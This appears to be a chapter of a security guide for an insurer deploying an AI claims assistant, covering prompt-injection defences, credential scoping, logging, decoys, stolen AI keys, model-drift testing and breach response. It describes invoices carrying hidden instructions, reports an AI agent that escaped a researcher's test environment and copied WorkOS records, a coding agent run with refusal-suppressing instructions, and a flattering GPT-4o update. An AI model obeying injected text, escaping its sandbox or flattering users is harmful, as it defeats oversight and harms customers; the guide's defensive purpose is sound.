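*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system that strictly limits what each part of an AI agent can read and do. One model sees only the trusted user's request and writes out the steps as a program. A second model reads the untrusted text and can extract information from it, but has no access to tools. Ordinary code runs the program, tracks where each piece of information came from and applies security rules before each action. On a standard set of agent tasks, the system completed 77% with provable security, compared with 84% for an unprotected agent.

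The loss of seven percentage points is modest for a system that could otherwise give away customer records. Writing the rules is the larger burden, because someone has to decide in advance which information may go where. Rules that are too strict block legitimate work, and staff will then ask for exceptions. Rules of this kind also cannot detect a dishonest invoice. A plumber can bill 900 dollars for a 300-dollar repair without hiding any instruction in the invoice, and the system will enter the false figure in the database because it is permitted to record prices.

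#### Asking a person first

Some actions are hard to reverse, such as sending a letter or telling a policyholder that a claim has failed. A person should approve these before they take effect. But approval works only if the person pays attention. Suppose the assistant handles 200 claims a day, makes four changes per claim and asks permission for each. At 15 seconds each, these 800 requests would take handlers a total of 3 hours 20 minutes a day. Since almost all would be harmless, many handlers would soon approve them without reading. This is *approval fatigue*, and it can be worse than having no approval step, because managers believe that someone is checking.

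Strict limits can replace most of these requests. Anthropic reported in October 2025 that confining its coding agent to approved files and network connections reduced permission requests by 84% in internal use. The insurer can similarly let the assistant draft assessments without approval, since a handler reads them anyway, and require approval only for closing a claim or contacting someone outside the company.

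The approval screen should show the exact change the application is about to make, with the old value beside the new one. It should not rely on the model's summary, because a hidden instruction can alter the summary as well as the action. Even a careful handler will miss a false value that looks plausible. Handlers therefore need a way to check important details independently, as they already do when they phone policyholders about new bank details.

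### Sending and keeping less data

Limits on access can't protect data that the insurer has already sent to someone else. To score whether an assessment follows the policy, the evaluation service needs the cause of the damage, the repair cost and the relevant policy terms, but not the policyholder's name, address or phone number. The application can replace these personal details with labels such as "Policyholder 1", and the list that links labels to people can stay inside the company. The application can also leave out the image of the invoice, which may show an address, and send only the text the service needs.

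Automatic replacement will miss some details, such as a neighbour's name in the description of a leak. Without the names, the evaluation service can't catch an assessment addressed to the wrong person, so the insurer has to run that check itself. Investigating an unusual failure takes longer too, because a developer has to match the trace with the original record.

Credentials need a stricter rule, because not recording them at all is more reliable than searching for them later. The application can record which tool the assistant used and which fields it changed, but leave out the part of the request that carries the token. As a second defence, the insurer can search for credentials before a trace leaves its systems. Cloudflare ran this kind of search on its support cases after they were stolen, looking for text that matched a known credential format or looked unusually random. The search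 will raise false alarms over claim reference numbers, which also look random, and miss passwords made of ordinary words. It mainly guards against passwords that policyholders or staff type into a message.

Finally, the insurer must decide how long the evaluation service should keep the remaining data. At 200 claims a day, a service that never deleted anything would hold 73,000 traces after a year. With a 30-day limit it would hold 6,000, and if the insurer sent only one claim in ten for scoring, it would hold 600. These limits would greatly reduce what a thief could take in a one-day break-in, but a thief who kept access for a year would still see every trace that arrived. Deletion can also remove evidence the insurer needs. If someone discovers in June that the assistant has made the same mistake since January, the service will already have deleted the early traces. The insurer should therefore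 keep its own protected copy for as long as it may need to investigate or defend a decision.

### The insurer's connector and trace store, redesigned

Suppose the insurer has 100,000 customer records. The first version of its connector used a handler's account and a 90-day token, because that was the quickest way to get the assistant working. The lead developer has since removed the permission to change bank details but changed nothing else.

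| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Account | A senior handler's | The assistant's own, with the lead developer as owner |
| Token lifetime | 90 days | One hour, with no refresh token |
| Records it opens | All 100,000 | The customer record for one open claim |
| Changes it allows | Everything except bank details | The draft assessment and the claim's status |
| Where it works | Any network | The application's own servers |
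| Closing a claim | Automatic | A handler approves the exact change |
| Traces sent out | Every claim, in full | One claim in ten, without credentials, contact details or images |
| Storage at the evaluation service | No limit | 30 days |

Many databases can't issue a token for a single record, so the developer builds a small service between the assistant and the database that can. When a handler opens a claim, the application requests a token for that claim from the service before the model reads the invoice, so nothing in the invoice can influence which record the token opens. The service then checks every request against the token and passes on only the permitted ones.

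A hidden instruction could still produce a misleading assessment of the plumber's own claim, but it could no longer expose another customer's record through the connector. The new service has its own database credential, which makes it an attractive target. If the service breaks down, handlers have to work without the assistant. The developer might need a few weeks to build it, and someone has to maintain it afterwards. A firm that can't build or maintain the service could still give the assistant its own account, restrict the network, shorten the token's life and limit the connector to reading records.

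The new token lasts one hour instead of 90 days, which is 2,160 times shorter, but the insurer's risk doesn't fall in proportion. The intruder at Cloudflare finished the final export in 3 minutes 22 seconds and could have run it 17 times in an hour. The ratio also leaves out how likely a theft is, how much the token gives access to, and whether the thief can get a new one.

The shorter token life helps most against thieves who find old copies. If a token slipped into a trace and someone stole the trace a week later, a one-hour token would be useless, while a 90-day token issued just before it was recorded would work for another 83 days. The shorter life helps least against an intruder who controls the insurer's application and can request fresh tokens. The limit of one claim per token matters more there, because the intruder would have to collect records as handlers opened claims, about 200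 a day, instead of copying all 100,000 at once. That would give the insurer much more time to notice.

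## Monitoring use and testing for changes in the model

Slowing an intruder down helps only if somebody is checking the right records. The insurer has to watch for misuse of its credentials, including those its suppliers hold, and for changes in the model's behaviour, which can happen without an intruder.

### What to record

To reconstruct a bad decision, an investigator needs to know who made the request, what text the model received and returned, and which model version answered. The investigator also needs the documents the application retrieved, the tool calls the model generated, and the result of each permission check. The table compares these needs with what Amazon Bedrock and OpenAI's API offer, according to the companies' documentation.

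| Record | Bedrock, with logging on | OpenAI's API | What the insurer's application must add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | The account or role that sent the request | The key and project | The claims handler and claim number |
| Prompt and answer | Full text | Stored responses, usually for 30 days, unless storage is off | A copy that lasts as long as the insurer needs it |
| Model version | The model's identifier | The model's name | The version it asked for |
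| Retrieved documents | Only the passages in the prompt | Only the passages in the prompt | Each document's name and version |
| Tool calls | The model's request to use a tool | The model's request to use a tool | Whether the tool ran, and what it changed |
| Permission decisions | Whether Amazon accepted the request | Changes to keys and account permissions | Whether the database accepted the change |
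| Serving software, hardware and exact weights | Only the supplier can see | Only the supplier can see | Nothing |
| Intruders reading data at the supplier | Only the supplier can see | Only the supplier can see | Nothing |

The identity row is the easiest to misjudge. All 200 of the day's claims reach the platform under the application's single account, so the platform's log can't show which handler opened each claim.

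In finished applications, the insurer's access to records of use depends on the plan. ChatGPT Enterprise and Claude Enterprise let an administrator export conversations with the user's name attached, but a handler's personal account leaves no record that the insurer can read.

Many logs, including Bedrock's record of prompts, are also off until the customer switches them on, and logging that starts after a break-in can't show what the intruder did. Northflank, which hosts other companies' applications, suffered a break-in in October 2026. TrustList's *Northflank tells every customer to rotate secrets after a breach* reports that audit logs are now on for every account, including free ones.

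### Keeping logs from becoming another store of secrets

A complete log of the assistant's work would contain policyholders' addresses and invoices, and would show minute by minute how each handler works. EU data protection law requires the insurer to collect no more personal data than it needs for a stated purpose, and to delete the data when that purpose ends. But if the log records only the time of each request, an investigator can't use it to find the hidden instruction that misled the model.

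The insurer can settle most of this conflict by keeping two stores. The security team's everyday store holds times, account names, claim numbers, model versions, document names, tool names and permission results, which are enough to detect most misuse of a credential. The full text goes into a separate encrypted store, after the same redaction the insurer applies to traces. An investigator can open it only for a named claim and with a colleague's approval, and the system logs each access. Investigations will take longer, and an analyst using the everyday store won't spot a strange sentence in an invoice. To catch such cases, an automated check can read the full text and pass on only the claim number and the reason for concern.

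Neither store should contain tokens, even expired ones. Okta examined data that criminals had stolen from 5,871 infected computers and found 44,791 tokens in a common format called JWT. Of these, 17.7% contained a readable name, email address or phone number, and those details remain useful to a fraudster after the token expires.

If the insurer sends its logs to an outside monitoring service, that service becomes another supplier holding policyholders' data and needs an entry in the inventory.

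### Why login alerts miss a stolen credential

Ordinary login alerts flag wrong passwords, unfamiliar devices, or one person logging in from two distant cities within an hour. A thief with a stolen token or API key doesn't log in, so doesn't trigger these alerts. Okta also describes browsers that load a stolen session and send traffic through a proxy, an intermediate computer that can hide the thief's real location.

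Supplier credentials are even harder to monitor with alerts designed for employees. The supplier's own software connects automatically, often at night and without a second login factor, so these alerts would either fire constantly or not cover the account. Uber's alerts did not fire while an intruder was using Fireworks' credentials.

The insurer can instead compare each use with a *baseline*, a description of normal activity. Upwind's *LLMjacking, what is it?* recommends recording the usual number of requests, the models in use and the activity of each account. For example, the evaluation service might normally collect its sample of traces from a storage folder every night, using a key that the insurer issued.

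| | Normal | Alert |
|---|---|---|
| Source | The service's published network addresses | Any other address |
| Hours | 1 a.m. to 2 a.m. | Any other time |
| Volume | About 20 traces a night | More than 40 in 24 hours |
| Resources | The folder of sampled traces | Any other folder, or a request to list all folders |

The insurer should ask the service what pattern to expect rather than rely only on its own measurements, because a baseline built from those measurements would include the activity of any intruder already present. Some alerts will have harmless causes, such as the service moving its collection to 3 a.m.

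An incident at WorkOS, which sells login software to other companies, shows that monitoring volume alone can detect an intrusion too late. The company's *Update for October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026) reports that an outsider first got into an internal sales tool on 25 October. The tool was open to the internet, accepted a weak credential meant for developers' own test machines, and had no limit on the rate of requests. On 30 October the outsider copied records in bulk, and an employee noticed unusually heavy use of a connected system only after the copying had finished.

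The outsider was an AI agent that had escaped from a security researcher's test environment. The researcher came forward and confirmed deleting the data, so the harm was small. But an alert on the first request from an unknown address might have given WorkOS five days' warning. Cloudflare's intruder also spent several days counting records before the final export, so an alert on the first unusual request may be more useful than one on a large request.

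#### Decoy records

A thief who works from the supplier's own network and takes 20 traces a night would match every line of the baseline. To catch them, the insurer can add decoys, which are records that nobody has a legitimate reason to open. It might put an invented policyholder in the customer database and a few invented traces beside the real ones, tell the evaluation service to skip those files, and raise an alarm whenever anyone reads them. Decoys can reveal a thief who reads the records but never tries the planted passwords described earlier.

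Decoys produce few false alarms, although backup programs need an exception because they read everything. Decoys also depend on a log of who reads each file, which many storage services leave off by default. A thief who happens to open only real records will not trigger a decoy.

Some evidence suggests that decoys work against people who abuse AI systems. Zenity Labs put decoy AI servers on the internet and caught three operators using them between March and May 2026. Two were running automated penetration-testing programs, and the third was running a coding agent with instructions designed to suppress its refusals. After Dragos's planted secrets exposed the thefts at three AI hosts, the routing service OpenRouter removed 125 connections to hosted models from its Zero Data Retention list, The Hacker News reported.

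### Stolen AI access for resale

Criminals who steal a key to an AI account can run models at the owner's expense or sell the access, a crime security researchers call *LLMjacking*. Google Cloud's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) describes break-ins that Mandiant, Google's incident response business, investigated. The Hacker News' *Google Warns LLMjacking Attacks Are Costing Some Enterprises Up to $1 Million* (2026) reports that charges passed 100,000 dollars in a single day in some cases, and that some organisations faced charges of 1 million dollars before they cut off the access.

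*LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the resellers run "LLM Mixers", gateways that pool stolen access for their customers. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) reports that one such service offered unlimited use of advanced models for about $60 a month and left a victim with almost $1 million in costs.

Thieves can also find keys in the settings that hosting companies store for customers, as they did at Fireworks. Bot Mutiny's *Northflank Tells Customers to Rotate All Secrets After Breach* (2026) reports that Northflank told customers on 30 October to assume an intruder had decrypted every environment variable. Customers then reported strangers using their AI keys, and Northflank advised everyone to check their AI suppliers' usage and billing logs. Two days later Trigger.dev, which runs background tasks for developers,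 disclosed that an attacker had reached some customers' variables, but *Security Disclosure* (Allam, 2026) does not mention any misuse of AI keys. At Railway, another hosting company, stolen keys led to about $740,000 of unauthorised AI use, according to TechRadar's *Cloud hosting firm Railway says recent breach leads to $740,000*.

*AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks* (Arghire, 2026) grouped the first three disclosures together. Two days later, WorkOS announced that its intruder was the researcher's escaped agent, so its case was not a theft of AI access.

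A customer's alerts can arrive before the supplier's warning. Northflank's monitoring raised an alarm at 11:43 UTC, and the incident became public at 13:40 UTC, according to the timeline in Cornelißen (2026, *Northflank*). A thief running up charges of 100,000 dollars a day could add more than 8,000 dollars to one customer's bill in those nearly two hours.

#### Spending limits and usage alerts

Without such alerts, even a huge theft can go unnoticed. *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lost about $600,000 worth of credits over three weeks. A researcher had put AI agents on a rented server, and a flaw silently switched off its login page. The attacker then asked an agent for its key. Heavy use probably looked normal because METR regularly runs evaluations, and the credits were free, so there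 was no bill to check. METR (2026) treated the theft as a near miss and increased its spending on security.

The insurer's use is much steadier. If it pays 2,000 dollars a month for the model, it spends about 67 dollars a day, so it could set an alert at 150 dollars and a hard limit at 300. But billing figures can arrive hours late, and at 100,000 dollars a day, an eight-hour delay would cost over 33,000 dollars. Counting requests is quicker. In one case Sugue describes, attackers made more than 500,000 requests in under eight hours, or over 1,000 a minute. At five requests per claim, the insurer makes only 1,000 a day.

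The limit should apply to the whole account as well as to each key. One attacker kept creating and deleting service accounts while watching the billing page, so an alert on any single service account might never have fired. In several other cases, the victim had never used the AI service that the attacker switched on. Google therefore recommends treating any unauthorised activation as a critical incident and setting quotas for each model. The insurer can set a quota of zero for models it doesn't use.

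A hard limit can also stop legitimate work. Auth0 points out that when a thief exhausts the allowance, every automated process that relies on the model suffers. Legitimate use might also exhaust the insurer's allowance, for example when a severe frost bursts pipes across the country. The insurer should give the assistant its own key and limit, set the alert well below that limit, and name someone who can raise the limit at short notice.

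A small theft may stay below every threshold, but the insurer can find it by comparing the platform's list of requests with its own application's log every day. Any request that appears only in the platform's list didn't come from the application. This check doesn't catch someone who abuses the assistant through the application, because those requests appear in both records.

Organisations should report a rise in spending to the security team as well as the finance department, as Sysdig advises. Pillar Security, which studied an earlier resale campaign, says attackers may also take data from conversation histories, which would be a greater loss than the bill.

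### How a hosted model changes under the same name

A supplier may offer a model under a general name that points to its currently recommended version. When the supplier points the name to another version, the model's answers can change even if the customer's code does not. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. The share of programming answers that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%, largely because the newer version added formatting marks around its code. An application that ran the answers directly would have stopped working, even though the generated code had not necessarily become worse.

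Suppliers can also update a model without changing the name that users see. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT. Its tests before the release had looked good, but the updated model began to flatter users and agree with them too readily. OpenAI started withdrawing the update three days after releasing it.

*Version pinning* means requesting one exact version of a model, often with a date in its name. The supplier promises to keep the same trained weights until it retires that version, but usually doesn't promise to keep the serving software, hardware or safety filters the same. In September 2025 Anthropic reported that three faults in its serving systems had degraded Claude's answers over the previous weeks. One fault sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for longer inputs. It affected about 0.8% of requests at first and 16% in the worst hour. Pinning a version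 would not have protected customers from these faults, and Anthropic's own tests had missed the problems that users reported.

In *Model Equality Testing* (2024), outside researchers Gao, Liang and Guestrin tested 31 commercial endpoints serving Meta's Llama models and found that 11 gave a different pattern of answers from the weights Meta had published. Such a difference is not necessarily harmful, and may come from a compressed copy that is cheaper to run. But a customer who had tested the published model and then used one of those 11 endpoints would have been using a slightly different model.

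CoSAI makes the model's developer responsible for publishing information about versions, and a contract can require notice of changes. Neither helps with a fault that the supplier hasn't noticed, so the insurer needs its own tests.

### Testing for a change

The Australian Cyber Security Centre advises organisations to test a model before use and periodically afterwards, and to protect the reference data, because tampering with those data would make any comparison invalid. The insurer's lead developer can follow this procedure:

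1. Build a fixed set of cases. It includes ordinary claims with known answers, claims that the assistant should pass to a person, and invoices with hidden instructions. The developer stores the originals where the assistant cannot change them.
2. Keep everything else the same, including the standing instructions, the tools and the documents available for retrieval.
3. Run each case several times. A model can answer the same prompt differently even with its randomness setting at zero, because a server processes requests in groups and the size of the group can affect tiny rounding errors. In 2025 the AI company Thinking Machines Lab sent one prompt to a model 1,000 times at that setting and got 80 different answers.
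4. Score the results with ordinary code where possible. For a hidden instruction, the code checks whether the assistant tried to make the forbidden change.
5. Compare the scores with a threshold set before the test, so that nobody can adjust it to excuse a disappointing result.
6. Accept the version, restrict what the assistant may do with it, or roll back to the previous one.

The developer accepts a new version that stays within every threshold. If a version handles claims well but follows hidden instructions more often, the developer can restrict it by requiring a handler to approve every change to a record. If it also gets ordinary claims wrong, rolling back is better, if the supplier still offers the old version. Rolling back may not help if the serving software caused the problem, because the old version may run on the same software. The insurer would then have to switch to its second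 tested model or return to manual work.

### How many cases a test needs

Suppose that hidden instructions succeed against the current version in 5% of cases, and that the insurer wants to detect a rise to 10%. It accepts a 5% chance of reporting a change, in either direction, when there is none. It also wants 80% *power*, which means an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real. A standard formula gives the number of independent cases, n, for each version:

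n = [1.96 × √(2p(1 − p)) + 0.8416 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is 0.05, p₂ is 0.10 and p is their average, 0.075. The number 1.96 comes from the 5% limit on false alarms and 0.8416 from the 80% power. The numerator is about 1.086 and the denominator is 0.0025, so n is about 434.4, which rounds up to 435 runs for each version, or 870 in total. If 22 of the 435 attacks succeed against the old version, the developer should report a change for the worse when 37 or more succeed against the new one.

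With 50 cases per version, the same approximation gives a power of only about 16%. The insurer would expect two or three successful attacks on the old version and five on the new one, and random variation can easily mask a difference that small. In about 22% of such comparisons, the worse version would do at least as well as the old one. False alarms are also a problem, because a model whose true rate is still 5% will let four or more attacks succeed about 24% of the time. A rise from two to four is therefore very weak evidence that the model has become worse.

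The 435 cases must be independent, and repeated runs of one invoice are not. If the developer writes 87 invoices and runs each five times to get 435 results, some invoices will succeed nearly every time and others hardly ever. With a correlation of 0.5 between runs of the same invoice, those results carry about as much information as 145 independent cases. A wider variety of invoices gives a better estimate of the overall rate, though repeated runs are useful for showing how erratic the model is on a particular invoice. The formula also treats the two versions' results as unrelated, but the developer runs the same invoices on both, so a method that compares them invoice by invoice may need fewer cases.

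An insurer that runs the full test every week should expect 2.6 false alarms a year from a model that hasn't changed, half of which would look like improvements. The developer should therefore restrict the assistant after a bad result and repeat the test with new invoices before rolling back.

A much smaller daily check can still catch a large fault. If Anthropic's routing fault had affected each request independently, 20 test requests sent in the worst hour would have had a 97% chance of including at least one misdirected request. When the fault began, it affected 0.8% of requests, and the chance would have been only 15%. A misdirected request might also have produced a normal answer.

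## Responding when a supplier is breached or withdraws

The insurer's own alerts won't catch every theft, so it may first learn of one from a supplier's email days or weeks later. It can't inspect the supplier's systems, and the supplier may not yet know what the intruder took. If the insurer has agreed in advance who may take which actions, it can still act immediately on what it controls, such as its credentials and logs.

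### The steps and who decides them

| Step | Who decides | What must be ready |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Cut the connection | Security team | A tested switch for each supplier, and a list of what stops working |
| 2. Revoke the credentials | Security team; the lead developer installs new ones | The credential register and written replacement steps |
| 3. Preserve the insurer's own logs | Security team | Storage from which the application's account can't delete anything |
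| 4. Establish what the supplier held | Lead developer | The data-flow diagram and a record of every trace sent |
| 5. Search for later use of exposed secrets | Security team | Several months of searchable logs |
| 6. Notify | Head of compliance | Regulators' reporting forms, draft letters and a list of deadlines |
| 7. Restore | Head of claims, on the security team's advice | Conditions for reconnecting, and a tested fallback |

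Someone should confirm that the notice is genuine by phoning a number from the contract, because attackers can use fake breach notices to steal keys. After the Mixpanel breach, OpenAI reminded customers that it doesn't ask for passwords, API keys or verification codes by email. The security team can disconnect the evaluation service before anyone confirms the notice, since the assistant works without it and a false alarm would lose only a few hours of scores. Cutting off the cloud platform would stop the assistant, so the head of claims decides whether to do it. If the head of claims doesn't answer within 15 minutes, the security team decides.

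A customer has to revoke a key with the company that issued it, because deleting it from the breached supplier's settings leaves the thief's copy working. Bot Mutiny reports that Northflank told its customers in October to revoke keys this way. After revoking the key, the lead developer should try it and check that the issuer rejects it. LiteLLM's staff had noted that their leaked master key needed revoking, but nobody revoked it.

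Replacing credentials after a breach can fail if even one is missed. *Your suppliers hold copies of your keys* (Heaton, 2026) describes how the hosting company Zeabur replaced its credentials after a breach in August but missed its administrators' tokens, which dated from January 2024 and never expired. In October an attacker used leaked internal credentials to read about 3.2 million customer settings from 321,810 accounts.

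If someone is already misusing a key, the team disables it immediately, even if that stops the assistant from working. If the replacement is only a precaution, the developer can install the new key first and disable the old one a few minutes later. The breached supplier gets no new key until it has contained the intrusion.

The insurer needs its own logs because a supplier's may have gaps. From November 2025 to February 2026, OpenAI failed to record some changes to customers' accounts, including the creation and deletion of API keys, because a new service lacked one setting. OpenAI learned of the problem from a customer. It could rebuild part of the record, but could not recover who made each change or from which network address. A customer investigating a suspicious key from those months would need its own records to find out who created it.

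The lead developer establishes what the supplier held by checking the insurer's own record of what it sent, then asking the supplier for the rest. After the Drift thefts, the search software company Elastic asked Drift's security team for additional logs. A supplier's first answer is often incomplete. *Notion Breach Fallout* (Gonzales, 2026) reports that Notion heard about real customer data only in Fireworks' second message, and that Notion later said keys for outside services had also been exposed.

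The search for misuse should start from the earliest date a thief could have had the secrets. According to Heaton, PingCAP, which runs the database service TiDB Cloud, announced on 19 October that someone had copied internal data between 9 September and 7 October. Its customers therefore had to search at least 40 days back. They also have to keep watching for misuse, because a thief may sell a key months later.

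Before the insurer reconnects, the supplier should explain how the intruder got in and what it has done to close that route. If it can't, the head of claims has to accept the remaining risk in writing or find another supplier.

### Braintrust asks its customers to replace their keys

Braintrust sells an evaluation service like the insurer's. Such services often use one model to grade another's work, so customers store keys to their AI accounts there. On 4 May 2026, Braintrust discovered that hackers had got into one of its Amazon cloud accounts, probably gaining access to those keys, according to SecurityWeek's *AI Firm Braintrust Prompts API Key Rotation After Data Breach*. Braintrust locked the account, emailed customers the next day and recommended that they all replace the organisation-wide AI keys they had stored with it.

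At that point Braintrust had confirmed that the breach affected one customer. Three others had reported suspicious jumps in AI use, which it was investigating with them (Paganini, 2026, *Braintrust security incident raises concerns over AI supply chain risks*). The company had found no wider exposure but couldn't rule it out, so every customer with a stored key needed to act urgently.

That work is quick if the customer has a list of its keys. Otherwise, it has to find out which keys it stored at Braintrust and which other programs use them. Suppose the insurer had given its evaluation service the same platform key that the claims assistant uses. Revoking the key would stop the assistant during the working day, so a nervous developer might wait until evening while the thief kept using the key. With a separate key for each supplier, the insurer could revoke the stolen one immediately without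 stopping the assistant.

Braintrust told customers to delete the old keys from its settings page, enter new ones and check the timestamps to confirm the change. A new timestamp shows that someone saved a new key at Braintrust, but the old key may still work at the model company, where a thief would use it.

The insurer can find these problems early by replacing one live key every three months and timing the work. If the replacement breaks a forgotten program, the developer adds that program to the register. The practice will probably be useful because evaluation services are attractive targets. In October an intruder used a key from an inactive account to get into Comet, which makes the evaluation tool Opik, and took 29 keys. An AI provider noticed the unusual activity and alerted Comet, according to Brinsa (2026), in *Your AI Evaluator Holds Keys Worth Stealing*.

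### What OpenAI's assurance covered

TanStack is a family of open-source software libraries. In May 2026 an attacker used its release process to publish 84 malicious versions of 42 packages, according to Sharma's *The OpenAI-TanStack incident shows why EU AI Act deployers need supplier-incident evidence*. Malware from those packages reached two OpenAI employees' devices.

OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (13 May 2026) reports that the malware took a limited number of credentials from internal code repositories that the two employees could open. Those repositories also contained the certificates that prove an app comes from OpenAI. The company hired an outside forensics firm and replaced the credentials. It found no evidence that anyone had accessed user data, compromised its production systems or altered its software, and it said that customers' passwords and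 API keys were not affected.

These assurances are useful, but a finding of "no evidence" is only as reliable as the search behind it, and means little if the logs would not have recorded the access. In its Q&A, OpenAI answers "No" when asked whether the incident compromised its products or user data, then explains that it found no evidence of this, which is a weaker claim.

OpenAI had also started introducing a waiting period for new packages, but the two devices did not have it yet. When a supplier says it has a control, a customer should ask how many of the supplier's machines it covers.

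A supplier's statement cannot cover the customer's own computers, because anyone, including the customer's developers, could install the malicious TanStack packages. Sharma argues that a customer should start its evidence file with the supplier's statement and document separately what the incident meant for its own systems. He adds that such an incident is not automatically a "serious incident" under the EU's AI Act.

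A customer of OpenAI could reasonably have asked for:

- the dates and logs that the investigation covered
- a summary of the forensics firm's findings
- confirmation of whether the stolen credentials gave access to any service the customer uses, and when OpenAI revoked them

OpenAI might have refused some of this, and the customer should keep a record of any refusal. It should also keep the results of a search for the malicious packages on its own machines, a list of computers with OpenAI's apps and when the apps were updated, and a signed decision about what to do, even if that is nothing.

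The customer should also save a dated copy of the statement. OpenAI gave Mac users until 12 June to update their apps, after which it planned to revoke the old certificate. Sharma, writing in August, gives the deadline as 26 June. OpenAI may have extended the deadline, but without dated copies a customer could not show which date it had been working to.

OpenAI's 30-day wait before revoking the certificate was a defensible exception to the rule to revoke quickly. Immediate revocation could have stopped Macs from installing its genuine apps or opening them for the first time, and OpenAI had another way to block most misuse. It had already blocked new apps signed with the old certificate from passing notarisation, Apple's check on software, so Macs would refuse a fake app unless the user overrode the warning. A customer with a stolen API key usually has no other way to block misuse, so the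 rule still applies.

### When the reporting deadlines start

If a supplier discovers a breach first, the insurer's deadlines under EU law generally start when the insurer becomes aware of it. Under EU data protection law, the insurer is the *controller*, which decides why and how to use the data, and the evaluation service is a *processor*, which handles data for the controller. The processor must tell the controller about a breach without undue delay. The controller then has 72 hours to notify the data protection authority, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, considers a controller aware once its processor has informed it.

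DORA sets separate deadlines for reporting to the financial regulator. In this invented case, the evaluation service has agreed to give notice within 24 hours, and the insurer treats the assistant as critical.

| Time | Event | Deadline it starts |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, 02:00 | An intruder copies 600 traces from the evaluation service | None |
| Wednesday, 14:00 | The service discovers the theft | Notice to the insurer by Thursday, 14:00, under the contract |
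| Thursday, 13:00 | The service tells the insurer | Data protection authority by Sunday, 13:00; financial regulator by Friday, 13:00, if the incident is major |
| Thursday, 17:00 | The insurer finds names that its redaction missed, and classifies the incident as major | First report to the financial regulator by 21:00 the same day |
| Thursday, 20:30 | The insurer sends that first report | A fuller report by Sunday, 20:30 |
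| Sunday, 11:00 | The insurer notifies the data protection authority and sends the financial regulator its fuller report | A final report to the financial regulator within a month |

The insurer classified the incident on Thursday afternoon, which moved its first DORA deadline from Friday to Thursday evening. It shouldn't delay classification to gain time, because the rules call for a prompt decision and the 24-hour limit applies anyway.

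The insurer met every deadline, but it learned of the theft only 83 hours after it happened. Policyholders whose details could expose them to serious harm, such as fraud, need a warning without undue delay, even if the investigation is unfinished.

The insurer's deadlines can also start before the supplier notifies it. If someone had opened a decoy trace on Monday, the insurer would have had to investigate promptly, and the 72 hours would have begun once the insurer was reasonably certain that the thief had taken personal data. A notice sent to a former employee's mailbox might also start the 72 hours, so suppliers need a shared address to send notices to, which someone reads at weekends.

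The authority accepts information in stages. The insurer should therefore report on time with what it knows and correct the report later, since a supplier's first count may be wrong.

### When a supplier stops providing the service

Suppliers also withdraw services, with anything from months of notice to none. A model's retirement is usually the easiest case to handle because the developer announces a date. The insurer can test a replacement before then, but pinning the old version won't keep it available afterwards.

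An outage comes without warning but often ends within hours, so it rarely justifies changing models. Handlers can assess the urgent claims themselves and leave the others until the service returns. A breach can also cause an outage. According to Heaton, in October the hosting company Railway told every customer to replace all their stored secrets and paused all deployments while it investigated. Installing a new key often requires a deployment, so the pause may have delayed some of those replacements.

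If a supplier becomes insolvent, it may have no staff left to return or delete data, whatever the contract says. The insurer should therefore export its evaluation scores and test cases every month, and ask the supplier to delete its data at the first sign of trouble. Zeabur is closing by the end of 2026, so its customers have to replace their exposed secrets and find another host at the same time.

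A supplier can also suspend a single customer, for instance if it mistakes the insurer's prompt injection tests for a real attack. Written approval for those tests and a named contact at the supplier should shorten the interruption.

### The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic

Governments can also end access. In 2026 the US Defense Department wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic would not allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons (Axios, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026).

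On 3 March Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a supply chain risk. On 6 March his department ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026). The department also cancelled its contracts with Anthropic and barred other contractors from subcontracting to the company, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

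Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws. In August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, struck down one designation and found that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, Reuters reported in *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

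The appeals court's majority read the second law as covering any supplier that shapes its product so that it won't perform certain functions, whatever the supplier's motive. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law requires deliberate subversion and doesn't apply to a company that openly enforces its terms.

Huamani (2026) reports in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* that a federal court decision lets the Pentagon continue to remove Claude and bar its use in Defense Department work. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably grant the request.

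The 180 days, counted from 6 March, ended on 2 September, 23 days before the appeals court ruled. Anyone who had to remove Claude could not safely wait for the ruling. Contractors also had to work out what the exclusion covered, because Lin had blocked Hegseth's broader order against doing any business with Anthropic. A contractor with a good inventory could identify which of its defence systems used Claude, including through a supplier, and leave the others unchanged. The insurer does no defence work, so the order would not apply to its assistant, but one of its suppliers might have to change models because of it.

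### Fallbacks

| Fallback | Where it helps | Where it fails | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second supplier | Retirement, suspension, insolvency, a ban on one developer | Both suppliers use the same cloud provider, and that provider fails | A signed contract, a separate key and a tested model |
| Model run by the customer | Loss of any outside model host | The rented machines fail, or nobody is available to look after them | Hardware, staff, security updates and a tested model |
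| Manual process | Loss of every model | Too many claims, or handlers who have lost practice | Access to the policy terms and database without the assistant |

A second model on the insurer's existing cloud platform is cheaper than a second supplier and protects the insurer if one model is retired, but not if the platform has an outage. The insurer has no server team, so a second supplier and a manual process suit it best.

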